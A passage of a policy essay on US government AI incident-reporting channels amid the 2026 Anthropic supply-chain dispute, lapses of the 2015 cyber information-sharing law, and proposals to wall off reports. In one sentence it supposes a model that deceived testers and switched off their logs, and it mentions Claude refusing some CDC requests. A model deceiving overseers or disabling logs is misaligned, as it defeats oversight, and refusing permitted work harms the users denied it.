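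Safety testing probably continued too, though the evidence is incomplete. Politico reported in April that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was examining Mythos's hacking ability, but Reuters could not confirm the report (*Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, 2026). Anthropic says government organizations tested the model but doesn't name them, and some may have been foreign. Although a judge had already blocked the ban by then, Politico described officials as quietly sidestepping it. Officials who feel they must be discreet about talking to a company may hesitate to call it about an incident.

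The clearest sign that incident contacts survived came in October, when Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications. In February, someone at the department had given instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the dispute with the military was still continuing when Anthropic made its report.

### What the courts decided

The courts have ruled differently because Hegseth relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order and one version of the designation. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other. For the next few months, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on new Pentagon contracts, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

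On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the law in her case covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic wasn't one. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view of Anthropic's motives, but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*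 that the court would probably grant it.

These rulings concern whose products the government may exclude, and they give Anthropic no right to have an official answer its calls. Officials have also contradicted each other about the company's status. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had resolved its problems with the administration, and Michael replied publicly that the designation still stood (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026)). A company in that position may find officials in one department willing to talk while another department is still trying to exclude it.

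In June 2026, the government issued an order, separate from this dispute, that placed export controls on Mythos and a consumer version, Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. The company briefly suspended everyone's access to be sure of complying, as Duque (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Customers lost access to a product, but Anthropic could still warn anyone it chose. Even the National Security Agency's use of an earlier version of Mythos apparently continued, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

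### When legal protection lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share and exempts that information from public records requests. It also bars federal and state governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though officials may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November when the shutdown ended. It has since lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026.

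Companies could still share warnings during the lapses, but with less protection if someone sued. A cautious company would have had its lawyers check each message, and that delay matters most for urgent messages. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites industry groups and federal officials who warned that a lapse could discourage sharing. These are predictions, mostly from people who wanted the law renewed.

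Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much sharing fell. The drop would be hard to measure because a warning that a lawyer holds back leaves no public trace. The shutdown was also set to send home about two thirds of the staff at the federal agency that receives such warnings. If fewer warnings circulated in October 2025, the staff shortage might explain it just as well as the absence of the law.

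Renewal now depends on disputes that have little to do with cybersecurity. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The House has put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill, partly because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran. A developer considering an automatic feed of warnings to the government can't know whether its lawyers will have to switch the feed off in a few weeks.

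The Department of Homeland Security had already abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. Operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services had met officials through the council since 2006. It was exempt from the rules that normally open federal advisory meetings to the public, so companies could discuss their weaknesses without revealing them to attackers.

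Ending the council left emergency phone lines connected. It was more like cancelling the meetings that keep contacts current, and in both cases the effect on warnings has not been measured. The department was preparing a successor in early 2026, but it is unclear whether that body has started work. The group that the White House announced in July 2026 deals with some of the same issues, but another lapse of the 2015 Act would weaken the related Gold Eagle initiative too.

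### Whether to wall off incident contacts

Some of these problems would be smaller if governments kept incident contacts separate from procurement, enforcement and political disputes. This could mean that a dispute is never grounds for closing the channel, or that officials are barred from using what they hear through it in a dispute. The arguments for these two rules differ a great deal.

A government has good reason to keep the line open. An official should take a developer's warning even if the government is suing the company, has stopped buying from it or dislikes its chief executive. Listening doesn't oblige the official to believe the warning or forgive the company. The government would give up a means of pressure, but a minor one. In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, and refusing its calls would have added little pressure. Congress would do better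 to require officials by law to take these warnings, since a president could cancel a policy with a social media post.

Restricting the use of information is harder to justify, but there are reasons to want it. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The government still cited the episode in court, and the appeals court counted what appears to be the same episode as evidence that Claude might fail the military. A lawyer at another developer could conclude that if the company helps one agency fix a fault, a different agency may later use that fault as grounds to exclude the company.

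Michael's several roles make this worse. He negotiated the contract with Anthropic and also wrote the risk assessment against the company, although the department's own rules assign that assessment to its intelligence undersecretary. Since October he has also been designing the process developers will use to report incidents. He may run it scrupulously, but Anthropic would have to trust that he won't use its reports against it in his next memo.

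The case against the wall is that a regulator must be able to act on what it learns. If a developer reported that its model had deceived testers and switched off their logs, it would be absurd for the navy to install that model on a warship because the one official who knew had to keep quiet. The appeals court majority wrote that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Officials can't judge what a product does if they have to ignore its failures. A company could also abuse the wall by reporting every embarrassing fact so that prosecutors couldn't use it.

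A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a compromise. It will require victims to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In general, governments may not regulate a company on the basis of information obtained solely from its report. But if the company doesn't report and the cybersecurity agency has to subpoena the information, the agency may pass it to regulators and prosecutors. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the agency has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the final rules, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*.

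An AI version could let officials use a report at once to protect people, for example by warning hospitals or taking the model off a warship. Anyone who wanted to fine the developer or exclude it permanently would have to gather evidence independently of the report. This seems better than barring officials from using reports at all or letting them use reports for any purpose, but protection and punishment can be hard to tell apart. Michael's memo described the exclusion of Anthropic as protection, and Lin called it punishment. A court or an independent inspector would need to be able to check which it was.

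### Whether a developer can threaten to stop reporting

A company can also threaten to stop reporting unless the government gives way. Anthropic doesn't seem to have tried this in 2026. It offered to help the department move to another supplier, and it briefed officials about Mythos. Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence of how other companies would act, particularly since it still wanted the government's business.

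Once the law requires reporting, a developer's threat to stop reporting altogether is less believable. Fines alone may not deter a company, since California's are tiny compared with the billions that a dispute like Anthropic's can put at stake. But a developer that openly refused to file a report would give the government an easy case against it.

The developer can still threaten to withhold whatever the law does not require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sends 20 reports a year, 4 of them required by law, and that the goodwill and warnings it gets in return for the other 16 are worth 4 units a year to it. While it is fighting over a contract worth 100 units, withholding those 16 reports for a year is worthwhile if doing so raises its chance of winning the contract by more than 4 percentage points. Once it has lost the contract for good, it would lose 4 units a year by withholding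 them and gain nothing, so officials have reason to doubt that it would continue.

A reporting duty therefore weakens the threat mainly by reducing what the government would lose. If the four required reports cover the most dangerous incidents, officials who refuse to give in would lose mostly reports of near-misses. They might also learn of incidents later, because a developer that does only the minimum can wait until the legal deadline, while a willing one may call the same night. A subpoena can force a company to hand over its records, but it is a poor way to get an engineer to explain quickly what an agent was probably trying to do.
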